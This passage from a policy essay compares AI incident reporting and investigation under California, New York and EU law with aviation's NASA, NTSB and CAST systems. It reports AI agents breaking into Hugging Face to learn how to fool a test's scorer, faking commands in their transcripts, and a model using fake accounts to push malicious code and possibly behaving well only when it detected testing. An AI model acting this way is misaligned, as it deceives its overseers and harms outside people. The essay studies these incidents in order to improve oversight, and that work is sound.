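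Ezell and his co-authors recommend separating what a report should include from what a company should keep and give to investigators on request. The European Code comes closer to this than the state laws, because signatories must keep the relevant documentation for at least five years. But even the EU template asks for the provider's own account of the cause, so a provider that has misunderstood the incident, or would prefer a harmless explanation, will pass its mistake or bias on to the AI Office. Whether anyone notices depends on who reads the report and what further information they can demand.

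### The offices that receive the reports

Cal OES takes reports through an online portal run by its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The office has experience with cyberattacks and emergencies, which would have been useful in the Hugging Face case. It is less clear that the office could assess a model that quietly does bad safety research. The portal's public page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains how to file a report but not who will analyse it. The law gives Cal OES no explicit power to demand a log or interview an engineer.

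New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is newer but has more ways to grow. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company, and as deputy director he will oversee the introduction of the RAISE Act. His background suits setting up a regulator, but analysing reports will also take people who have trained and tested models.

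DIGIT should be able to pay for some of them, because large developers will contribute to the regulator's costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The financial regulator that houses DIGIT has built up a specialist team before. It tripled the number of staff overseeing virtual currency companies, according to a former head of its research and innovation division in testimony published by the New York State Assembly. DIGIT's rulemaking power might also let it ask for more than the four items.

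In November, New York's attorney general announced a separate AI unit to enforce state AI laws and investigate harms, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit could in principle leave DIGIT freer to study incidents. But DIGIT also helps to enforce the RAISE Act, so it will not have the independence from enforcement that makes pilots trust NASA.

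The AI Office has the strongest powers of the three. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and information about a general-purpose model. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model, bring in independent experts, and ask for access to the model and its source code. A scientific panel of outside experts can also alert the office to a risk. An AI Office analyst who doubted a provider's explanation could therefore try to test that explanation, while an analyst at Cal OES would largely rely on the provider's goodwill.

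### Databases built from news reports

Volunteers and researchers have been collecting AI incidents from public sources for years. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone and publishes those that pass an editorial review. Its founder, Sean McGregor, began the work in 2018 with aviation as a model. The database lets people study many kinds of harm that the frontier AI laws mostly don't cover, from deepfake fraud to chatbots' alleged role in suicides.

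But such a database can include an incident only after someone has made it public. The public learned of the hijacked German website, for example, only months after the hijacking. Even then, news stories rarely include the prompts and logs that would explain an agent's behaviour. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that these databases lack support from industry and government, and that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society.

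McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that he had hoped companies and governments would collect and share their own incidents, but after eight years they mostly have not. He blames companies' fear of liability. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because governments already have systems for sharing information about software vulnerabilities and companies object less. That would be a practical start and would cover events like the Hugging Face break-in, but it would leave out the GPT-6 Astra finding, which involved no security failure.

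MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort the database's incidents by type and severity of harm, among other criteria. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of how well they do this. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents in five ways, then discussed their differences and agreed on final answers. The researchers compared those answers with the classifications of eight models.

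The two people did not agree very well. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On three of the five classifications, several models matched the final answers at least as closely as the two people had matched each other. The models had the most trouble with the EU AI Act's risk levels, where four of the eight did worse than chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on all five classifications.

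Ten incidents is a tiny sample, and the researchers scored the model on the same ten they had used to improve its instructions. Even in aviation, though, experts often disagree about how to classify safety reports, and the same person has classified the same document differently at different times, according to *Classification of Aeronautics System Health and Safety Documents*. Models could plausibly do some of the initial sorting, particularly as the leading ones are now well ahead of those that MIT tested. However, a model can put a two-sentence report in the right category and still be unable to tell why the incident happened, because better sorting doesn't supply missing facts.

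### Why the reports give counts but not rates

If the number of reports about deceptive models doubled in a year, the models might have become more deceptive, or companies might have run twice as many agents, installed better monitors or become more willing to report. An analyst couldn't tell which of these had happened from the count alone. To calculate a rate, the analyst would also need to know what share of events people report and how much activity could have led to one.

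The FAA therefore advises against using ASRS data to measure trends, although it considers the reports very effective for finding hazards. For example, the growth in ASRS reports since the 1990s does not mean that flying has become more dangerous.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the share of events that get reported. Dolbeer (2015), cited by Wei and Heim, estimated that the FAA's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. But this is weak evidence of how often people report other events, such as mistakes that only the pilot knows about.

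NASA once tried to measure rates of safety events directly by asking a sample of airline pilots how much they had flown and which events they had experienced. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, called the project a successful proof of concept but thought the survey needed changes before it restarted. The National Academies found that 15% of pilots claimed to have flown more than 150 hours in 60 days, which was unlikely given the rules on flying time. Some claimed 400 to 600 hours. If pilots misremember their hours that badly, estimates of rare events based on their answers may be far off.

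In AI, logs are a better source for an incident rate than voluntary reports. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, were involved in its intrusions. The figure applies only to those tests and to intrusions that the log search could detect. But another developer could run a similar search and compare the results, which would not be possible with a dozen voluntary reports, however detailed.

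### How quickly a pattern would appear

Reports can still reveal a new hazard without giving its rate, provided enough of them arrive in time. The expected number is:

reports = events × share noticed × share above the reporting threshold × share reported

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that agents at all the frontier developers get around their controls in the same new way 200 times a month, that staff notice 30% of these events, and that an analyst would recognise the pattern after three reports.

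| | Compulsory reports of severe events | Voluntary reports of any event |
|---|---|---|
| Events a month | 200 | 200 |
| Share noticed | 30% | 30% |
| Share above the threshold | 1% | 100% |
| Share reported | 90% | 10% |
| Reports a month | 0.54 | 6 |
| Average time to three reports | Over five months | About two weeks |

The compulsory system gets far fewer reports than the voluntary one, even though companies comply 90% of the time. Stricter enforcement would hardly help, since perfect compliance would raise the number only from 0.54 to 0.6 reports a month. Lowering the threshold to cover 10% of the events would raise it to 5.4 a month. The voluntary system would match the compulsory system's 0.54 even if people reported only 0.9% of what they noticed.

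Anthropic's release pages date Claude Fable 5 to June 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 to September and Claude Fable 5.2 to November, which is a new model every two or three months. On the invented numbers, a developer working at that pace would release about two more models in the five months before the third compulsory report arrived. If the reports came in at random, the chance of getting three within two and a half months would be only about 15%.

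The example makes voluntary reporting look better than it might be in practice. It assumes that analysts would recognise the important reports among the trivial ones, and that engineers would report 10% of what they saw. Engineers who fear for their jobs might report almost nothing. The example also requires three reports to reveal a problem, but one detailed report can be enough, as when OpenAI's public account led Anthropic to search its logs. A short compulsory report is much less likely to reveal a problem by itself, because an analyst who does not know the cause has to wait for more cases to see what they have in common.

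### Separate systems for learning and accountability

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, drugs, railways and dams. They describe a reporting system by seven choices: its goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close an event must come to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does with the report.

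The goal largely determines the other choices. A system meant to help people learn should make reporting safe and easy, while one meant to hold companies accountable has to identify them and may lead to penalties. Wei and Heim found few systems that do both, and suggest that a government with both goals may need more than one system. American aviation has several. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, alongside its enforcement work.

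Several reporting systems can also collect more of the facts than one. In the study of wildlife collisions, controllers and their colleagues supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7% from other sources. Evidence about AI incidents can be divided even more sharply. Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence about the break-in at Hugging Face, so a system that took reports only from developers would have missed the part Hugging Face held.

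*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes requiring companies to report a narrow set of severe events and letting them and others report less serious ones voluntarily. The researchers worry that a broad or vague duty to report would discourage people from taking part or overwhelm the agency with poor reports. They also doubt that governments have enough expertise, noting that most state legislatures have no technical advisers of their own. The federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of only $10 million in 2024.

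The state laws already provide something close to the compulsory reporting in this proposal. They do little for voluntary reporting, which would produce most of the early warnings if the invented numbers above were right. A separate channel for near misses would also fit Wei and Heim's advice, since it could be used for learning and the compulsory channel for accountability.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. NASA's contract for processing ASRS reports costs less than a third of that $10 million. An AI incident reporting system would receive far fewer reports, though each would take longer, because reading an agent's logs is much more work than screening a pilot's form. It would also need analysts who understand how frontier models behave, and many people with that knowledge work for the companies whose incidents they would be analysing.

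## Who finds the cause

Even a detailed report contains only what the person or company filing it knew and chose to include. To establish why an incident happened, someone has to examine the evidence, question the people involved and be free to disagree with them. The NTSB does this in American aviation. No AI law creates a similar body, so developers mostly investigate their own incidents, with whatever outside help they choose.

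### An NTSB investigation from start to finish

On 5 January 2024, a door-sized panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an exit that the airline didn't need. Everyone on board survived.

The NTSB keeps specialists on call for such events and sends a team under an investigator-in-charge. The investigator-in-charge decides which subjects, such as structures, maintenance records or human performance, need their own group. In this case, the team reached Portland the next day. Until investigators arrive, Part 830 requires the operator to preserve the wreckage, the recorders and all relevant records. The NTSB can then take custody of them, enter premises, test parts and issue subpoenas. Its investigation takes priority over other federal agencies' investigations unless the Attorney General decides,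 after consulting the NTSB's chair, that the cause may have been a crime.

Evidence can still disappear. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it had recorded over the accident before anyone saved the audio. Boeing could not find any record of workers opening the door plug at its factory.

The NTSB has only about 400 staff for all forms of transport and can't employ an expert on every aircraft, so it invites organisations whose people or products were involved to become parties to the investigation. Here the parties included Alaska Airlines, Boeing, its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, several unions and the FAA. Parties contribute technical staff, who work under the NTSB's investigators, but may not send lawyers or insurers. The parties help establish the facts and can propose findings, but they take no part in the NTSB's analysis or its decision about the cause.

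In a preliminary report a month after the accident, the NTSB said that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory. Workers had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and a photograph that Boeing employees had sent each other showed it closed again without the bolts.

The investigation went on for another 16 months. The NTSB put interview transcripts, photographs and its investigators' factual reports in a public docket, where anyone could check them, and held a two-day hearing. In June 2025 its members met in public and voted on the probable cause. They blamed Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts, listed weak FAA oversight as a contributing factor, and made recommendations to both. If the investigators had stopped at the missing bolts, airlines would have checked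 their door plugs, but Boeing's workers could have gone on removing other parts without recording it.

### Prevention, blame and the influence of the parties

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention contains ICAO's standards for accident investigation. It makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and says that "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". Governments can still prosecute and victims can still sue, but only in separate proceedings.

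American law reinforces the separation by barring the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over that accident (49 U.S.C. 1154(b)). The NTSB's regulations apply this bar to the report containing its conclusions, but let courts admit its investigators' factual reports. A passenger suing Boeing could therefore show a jury the facts about the missing bolts, but not the NTSB's view of why they were missing. This gives the parties less reason to fight over the wording of the probable cause, although that wording still affects their reputations and what regulators do next.

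Even so, critics think the parties have too much influence. RAND, a research organisation, studied the system at the NTSB's request and warned in 2000 that companies expecting lawsuits had a conflict of interest when they helped to investigate. It advised the NTSB to use independent experts more.

The investigation of USAir flight 427 shows both the danger and the NTSB's ability to resist it. The Boeing 737 rolled over and crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing all 132 people on board. Boeing argued that the pilots had probably caused the rudder movement. After four and a half years, the NTSB concluded that a valve had most likely jammed and moved the rudder in the opposite direction from the pilots' command. The jam would have left no mark, but tests showed that it could happen when hot hydraulic fluid was forced into a very cold valve. A near miss in 1996 also helped. An Eastwind Airlines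 crew had a similar problem but landed safely, so the investigators could interview the pilots and examine an intact aircraft.

The NTSB can also discipline a party. In June 2024, Boeing shared unpublished details of the door plug investigation with reporters and speculated about the cause. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation and barred it from questioning witnesses at the hearing.

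### Who can compel evidence under the AI laws

California's SB 53 requires Cal OES to review reports from developers, but does not require anyone to investigate the incidents. Covino and colleagues expected the state laws to do little to compel answers about the Hugging Face intrusion. California's Attorney General sent OpenAI subpoenas, but he was looking for violations of the law, and he complained that he received little.

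Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate its own serious incidents without delay, assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authorities. The provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. This protects evidence much less than NTSB custody does, because the provider does not need permission to make the change. A company could apparently retrain a faulty model the same day it informed the authorities.

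The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified. Its task is to protect people from an unsafe product, for example by ordering a recall, and it has no duty to publish an account of the cause. It has a right to the system's documentation and training data, and in some cases to the source code. The Act also requires providers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months and hand them over on request, but the Digital Omnibus postponed those rules.

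| Regime | Who looks for the cause | Who could compel logs or access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | The NTSB, with help from the parties | The NTSB (for aircraft and recorders) |
| California SB 53 | Nobody in particular; Cal OES reviews the report | The Attorney General, by subpoena in a legal investigation |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody in particular; the new state office receives the report | The state's attorney general, and perhaps the new office if its rules provide for it |
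| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider | The national authority or, for some systems, the AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The provider | The AI Office |

The AI Office's powers are the closest to the NTSB's, because it can demand information about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself. But it has been able to do so only since 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It also enforces the rules the provider may have broken, so a provider's lawyers would probably treat its questions as the start of a case against their client.

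Congress could also investigate. In September, senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) called for an inquiry into systemic failures that could lead to regulation. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but they have few people who could interpret a model's logs.

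A private lawsuit might also bring out evidence. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. If it goes ahead, the group could ask the court to order OpenAI to produce documents, but it would be looking for proof of its claim, which may not explain what caused the incident.

### The outside review of the Hugging Face intrusion

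The most thorough outside investigation of an AI incident so far was voluntary. On 29 July 2026 OpenAI agreed to let three researchers examine how its agents had behaved. Two came from METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and are unusually frank about the conditions they worked under.

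They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. They spent six days at its offices over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine researchers, and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. They also had 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents built inside OpenAI's software repository.

The review corrected OpenAI's public account of why its models broke into Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had said in July that they were after the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that proved a task complete, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by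 cheating. As far as the reviewers could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Like OpenAI's report, the review traced much of the cheating to impossible tasks. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. The review also points to a practical fix, stopping agents from seeing each other's activity in shared software, which the explanation "the model wanted the answers" would not suggest.

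The review was severely limited. OpenAI chose the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. That question was fair, but it was also the one most likely to place part of the cause outside the model. The agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

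The researchers could not run the prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had cut off access to the model. They depended on OpenAI for data, and for the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gap, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader set, which led them to revise their report substantially. An investigator with subpoena power could have insisted on the broader set from the start.

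The three researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report, apart from the basic terms of the review, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also admit that, while drafting, they kept in mind that a harsh report might deter companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing suggests that they hid a finding. But NTSB investigators do not have this worry, because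 they do not need Boeing's permission to investigate its next accident.

One advantage of the arrangement over a statutory inquiry was speed. The report came out on 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in and on the same day as OpenAI's own. OpenAI also handed over transcripts that a company under subpoena might have spent months fighting to withhold.

Other agreements have given reviewers less. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's account of its models' risks using only that document. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it did not, and it removed nothing. The reviewers expect better terms next time. If a company did veto a review, though, the public might never know the review had existed.

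### Tracing a cause in a model

AI investigators can repeat an incident, which gives them an advantage over aviation investigators, who can't fly the same aircraft into the same storm again. A developer can restart an agent from the same point as often as it likes and change one condition at a time. If the agents stop attacking other systems when every task is solvable, the impossible tasks were probably part of the cause.

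Repeating a test works less well when behaviour varies between runs. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, an investigator who repeated the test once would have a 79% chance of missing the behaviour, while ten repeats would reveal it about 90% of the time. The intrusions in Anthropic's first log search were much rarer, involving about one run in 23,500. At that rate, an investigator would need some 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

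Even when investigators agree on what happened, they can disagree about why. In one of the institute's runs, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether this was because of better training or because the newer models detected that they were being tested. Better training would mean the problem is partly solved, but if the models behaved well only because they detected the test, the problem may return in real use. Aviation investigators do not have this difficulty when they test a part such as a valve, because the part cannot detect the test and change its behaviour.

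*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues more generally that a harmful action does not by itself show that a model meant harm. A simple filter might be enough to stop a model that got around a rule through confusion, but a model that was deliberately subverting the rule would get around the filter too. Developers need to know which they are dealing with, and the action may look the same in both cases.

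Causes in a model's surroundings are usually the easiest to find. Anthropic traced its intrusions to a test environment that was connected to the internet by mistake, but its first search for incidents was incomplete. Preparing for an outside review by METR led it to a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, before METR had read anything. The intrusion was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic had overlooked until August, when it was gathering transcripts to share. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

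It is harder to explain why the models carried on once they were online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This describes the models' behavior well but doesn't identify what in training caused it.

Developers can sometimes find a cause in training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users excessively. Within days, the company concluded that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had, together with other changes, weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI had an unusually good chance of finding the cause because the behaviour was common, appeared suddenly and followed a short list of changes. By contrast, it did not find the exact cause of GPT-6 Astra's poor safety research.

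Little public work has examined what in training caused the agents to attack Hugging Face. One OpenAI researcher told the outside reviewers that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases. That could explain why hundreds of them accepted assignments from strangers on a message board, but the question was outside the review's scope. Testing this explanation might require retraining the model without the collaboration training and checking whether the behaviour disappeared, which could be extremely expensive for a frontier model.

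Agents can also tamper with the evidence. At least 96 of the transcripts from the Hugging Face case, more than 7%, contained commands that an agent had faked. The fakes the reviewers found were small, obvious tests, but the reviewers could not rule out subtler ones. An investigator would want copies of the logs stored on a system the agents could not reach.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. After Russian hackers broke into federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds, President Biden ordered a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its part-time members were senior officials and security experts from private companies.

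The board completed three reviews. The first covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software package, and the second covered a group of young hackers called Lapsus$. The third, published in April 2024, covered a Chinese group that used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

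The Microsoft review is the best evidence that such a body can do something a company will not do alone. In September 2023, Microsoft published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key. It later realised that it had no evidence for a central part of it, but corrected its public statement only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Neither the board nor Microsoft found out how the hackers had stolen the key.

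The board also had serious weaknesses. It could not issue subpoenas, and Congress did not act on the department's request to give it that power. Microsoft cooperated, but another company might not have. Some members worked for Microsoft's competitors and had to recuse themselves from that review. The board never reviewed the SolarWinds attack, although the president's order had named it as the first subject.

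On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the department's acting head dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, citing a commitment to eliminate the misuse of resources. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies, and never finished. The department could end the board with a memo because Congress had not established it by law. The NTSB is better protected, though not completely. Trump removed its vice chair in May 2025, but its investigations continued.

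### Proposals for an AI investigator

A week after OpenAI's announcement, METR said that outside researchers conducting an independent investigation should be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar events, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In the review it helped conduct soon afterwards, METR got the interviews and most of the relevant transcripts, but not the main model or the training data.

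METR can probably afford to do more of this work, since it reports raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to investigate incidents. But this funding does not give it a right of entry. METR had documented 44 earlier cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, so any investigator would have to choose which to examine in depth, as the NTSB does.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would make a government agency responsible for finding the cause. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger of, for example, helping with a major cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, even if it hurt nobody, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. The agency could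 then study the model, including its internal workings, and obtain the relevant documents. It could also order every relevant developer, not only the one that had the incident, to fix the weakness it found.

The definition of an incident is clever because it makes developers state in advance what would surprise them. But it also gives them a reason to claim as little as possible in their safety cases, so someone would have to reject vague ones before release. As written, the proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would exclude the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion. Ortega notes that safety cases could in principle cover internal use too.

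A bigger difference from aviation is that one agency would both find causes and order fixes. This would avoid good recommendations that nobody adopts. But the FAA's oversight was part of what went wrong with the door plug, and the NTSB could say so because it had not been responsible for it. If Ortega's agency had approved a bad fix after one incident, it would have to investigate its own mistake after the next.

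An AI investigator could also borrow the party system. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, reports that confidentiality clauses often stop the companies that build a model and those that use it from seeing each other's data. After an incident, each can blame the other. As parties to one investigation, they would have to show their evidence to the same people. In the Hugging Face case, the parties could have included OpenAI, Hugging Face and the makers of the test.

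Trade secrets would make a public docket difficult, as the cap on quotations in the Hugging Face review suggests. That is a reason to let the investigator, rather than the company, decide what to withhold. The NTSB also handles confidential designs. Federal law forbids it to publish cockpit voice recordings, but it can release a written transcript of the relevant parts.

### Whether California's assessors could do it

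California may soon have more people with some of the necessary skills. In 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety risks of AI systems, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. Professional assessors would know how to test models and read a developer's safety documents, and Cal OES staff may not.

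But assessing a potential risk differs from investigating an incident. If a developer won't provide enough information, an assessor can decline to approve the system, but an investigator needs a legal right to the logs, because the incident has already happened and the developer may not want it explained. Assessors who rely on developers for business would also have a reason to be lenient, much as METR and Redwood worried about discouraging future invitations.

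An assessor who had approved the system that failed would have a further conflict, because the cause might include something the assessor had missed, just as the causes of the door plug accident included failures in the FAA's own oversight. California could avoid this by letting a public investigator with subpoena power hire technical experts from among assessors who had never assessed the developer. There are so few frontier developers, though, that it might be hard to find an experienced assessor who had not worked with the company under investigation or one of its rivals.

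## How lessons reach the people who can act on them

Once somebody knows why an incident happened, the lesson still has to reach the people who can prevent the next one. Aviation passes lessons on in several ways, only some of which require the recipient to respond. Under the AI laws, information goes mostly to governors, legislators and other authorities, and developers can choose whether to warn each other.

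| Aviation's route | Who receives the lesson | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS alert message | Whoever can fix the hazard, such as an FAA office, an airport or a manufacturer | Nothing |
| CALLBACK and the ASRS database | Anyone who wants to read them | Nothing |
| NTSB recommendation | A regulator, company or other organisation | The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, must reply within 90 days; companies need not |
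| Airworthiness directive | Everyone who operates the aircraft concerned | Comply, or stop flying it |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team plan | The airlines, manufacturers and FAA offices that agreed to it | Carry out what they agreed |

### Warnings from ASRS

When ASRS analysts spot a hazard, they send a de-identified alert to the organisation best placed to fix it. For example, an airport manager might learn that several crews had confused a taxiway with a runway. NASA cannot order the airport to repaint its markings. Recipients answered most of the early alerts, but an answer can be an explanation of why the recipient disagrees.

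CALLBACK, the monthly ASRS newsletter, prints extracts from reports on a common theme, mostly in the reporters' own words. Accascina notes in his CircleID essay that CALLBACK and the ASRS database are open to every pilot, including those who don't work for an airline. A newsletter like CALLBACK could have carried United's 1974 warning about the Dulles approach to TWA's pilots too, although nobody could have required them to read it.

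### From a near miss to a new rudder

The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any part of them. The NTSB publishes the replies and judges whether the action taken was acceptable. By its own count, recipients have acted on more than 80% of its recommendations. That figure does not show how long they took, and a small change to a manual counts the same as a redesigned aircraft.

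An airworthiness directive is a binding order from the FAA to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part. The FAA can issue one before anyone knows the full cause. The day after a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, the FAA issued an emergency directive grounding about 171 similar aircraft until their operators had inspected them.

Other fixes take much longer. The Eastwind 737's near miss happened in June 1996. That October, while still investigating the USAir crash, the NTSB sent the FAA recommendations about the 737's rudder. In 1997 the FAA ordered airlines to install a redesigned valve. In its final report in 1999, the NTSB also called for a rudder system with a reliable backup, and an FAA engineering team then found more ways the existing system could fail. In 2002 the FAA ordered a new rudder control system for the whole fleet and gave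 airlines six years to install it.

The last deadline fell in November 2008, more than 12 years after the Eastwind near miss, and two 737s had already crashed before that flight. The process was slow, but at each step a particular organisation had to answer or act, and the NTSB could say publicly that the first fix was not enough. Neither safeguard applied to TWA's 1970 letter about approach clearances.

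### Choosing fixes together

Airlines and regulators also look for fixes they would not find by studying a single accident. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), formed in 1997, brings together the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions, with one chair from government and one from industry. Its analysts study a group of similar accidents and list the problems that contributed to them. Other specialists then work out which remedies are practical and what they would cost. The members agree on a plan and on who will carry out each part.

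To compare possible remedies, CAST estimates how much of the risk each would remove. In simplified form:

risk removed = share of past risk from this kind of accident × chance that the fix would have prevented it × share of the fleet with the fix

Suppose one kind of accident accounts for 20% of the risk, a new warning device would have prevented half of those accidents, and 80% of aircraft will carry it. The device would remove about 8% of the total risk. These numbers are invented, and CAST's estimates depend on expert judgement, but with this method members have to compare an expensive device with alternatives such as better training.

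One of the first problems CAST worked on was crews flying aircraft into the ground by mistake, as happened on TWA 514. Its plan included equipment that compares an aircraft's position with a terrain map and warns the crew. The FAA made this equipment, which industry had helped to choose, compulsory for airliners. Once safety measures are in place, CAST uses flight data from many airlines to check whether a hazard is becoming less common. If terrain warnings kept sounding at the same airport, for instance, the approach there might need changing.

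### What the AI laws send back

California's first report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027. Under SB 53 (text on Counsel Stack), it will contain anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed. The law requires Cal OES to send the report to the legislature and the governor, but does not explicitly require it to publish the report. The public will probably see it anyway, because the state's online entry for the report (State of California, *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) has a space for a link.

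The report may contain very little. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold, so the report could omit the best-known AI incident of 2026. Even for incidents that qualify, a table of totals would not show an engineer what to check.

New York's report will come a year later, on 1 January 2028, but could be more useful. Under the RAISE Act's reporting section (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026), it will include the same anonymised totals, plus anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes it recommends to the law. The office could therefore explain a recurring fault and suggest a remedy. Still, an incident reported in January 2027 might not appear for almost a year. At the recent pace of one new model every two or three months, a developer could release four or five more models before then.

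Both states can pass individual reports to other authorities sooner. New York's office must consider sending them to the state's attorney general where appropriate. Neither law lists other developers among the possible recipients. An office could perhaps write a general warning that reveals no secrets. Neither law's reporting section forbids or requires this.

A future federal reporting rule might reduce what California learns. California and New York can both let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of reporting under state law. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each federal report when they file it. California's reporting section has no such requirement, so Cal OES might have to ask federal officials for reports it would otherwise have received directly.

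Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident involving a high-risk system. Once the high-risk rules take practical effect, this should let officials connect similar incidents in different countries. Reports about general-purpose models already go to the AI Office. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion. It also notes that the EU rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

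### Who can order a change

None of these laws requires anyone to warn other frontier developers about a fault they might share. They differ on whether the developer that had the incident must fix the problem.

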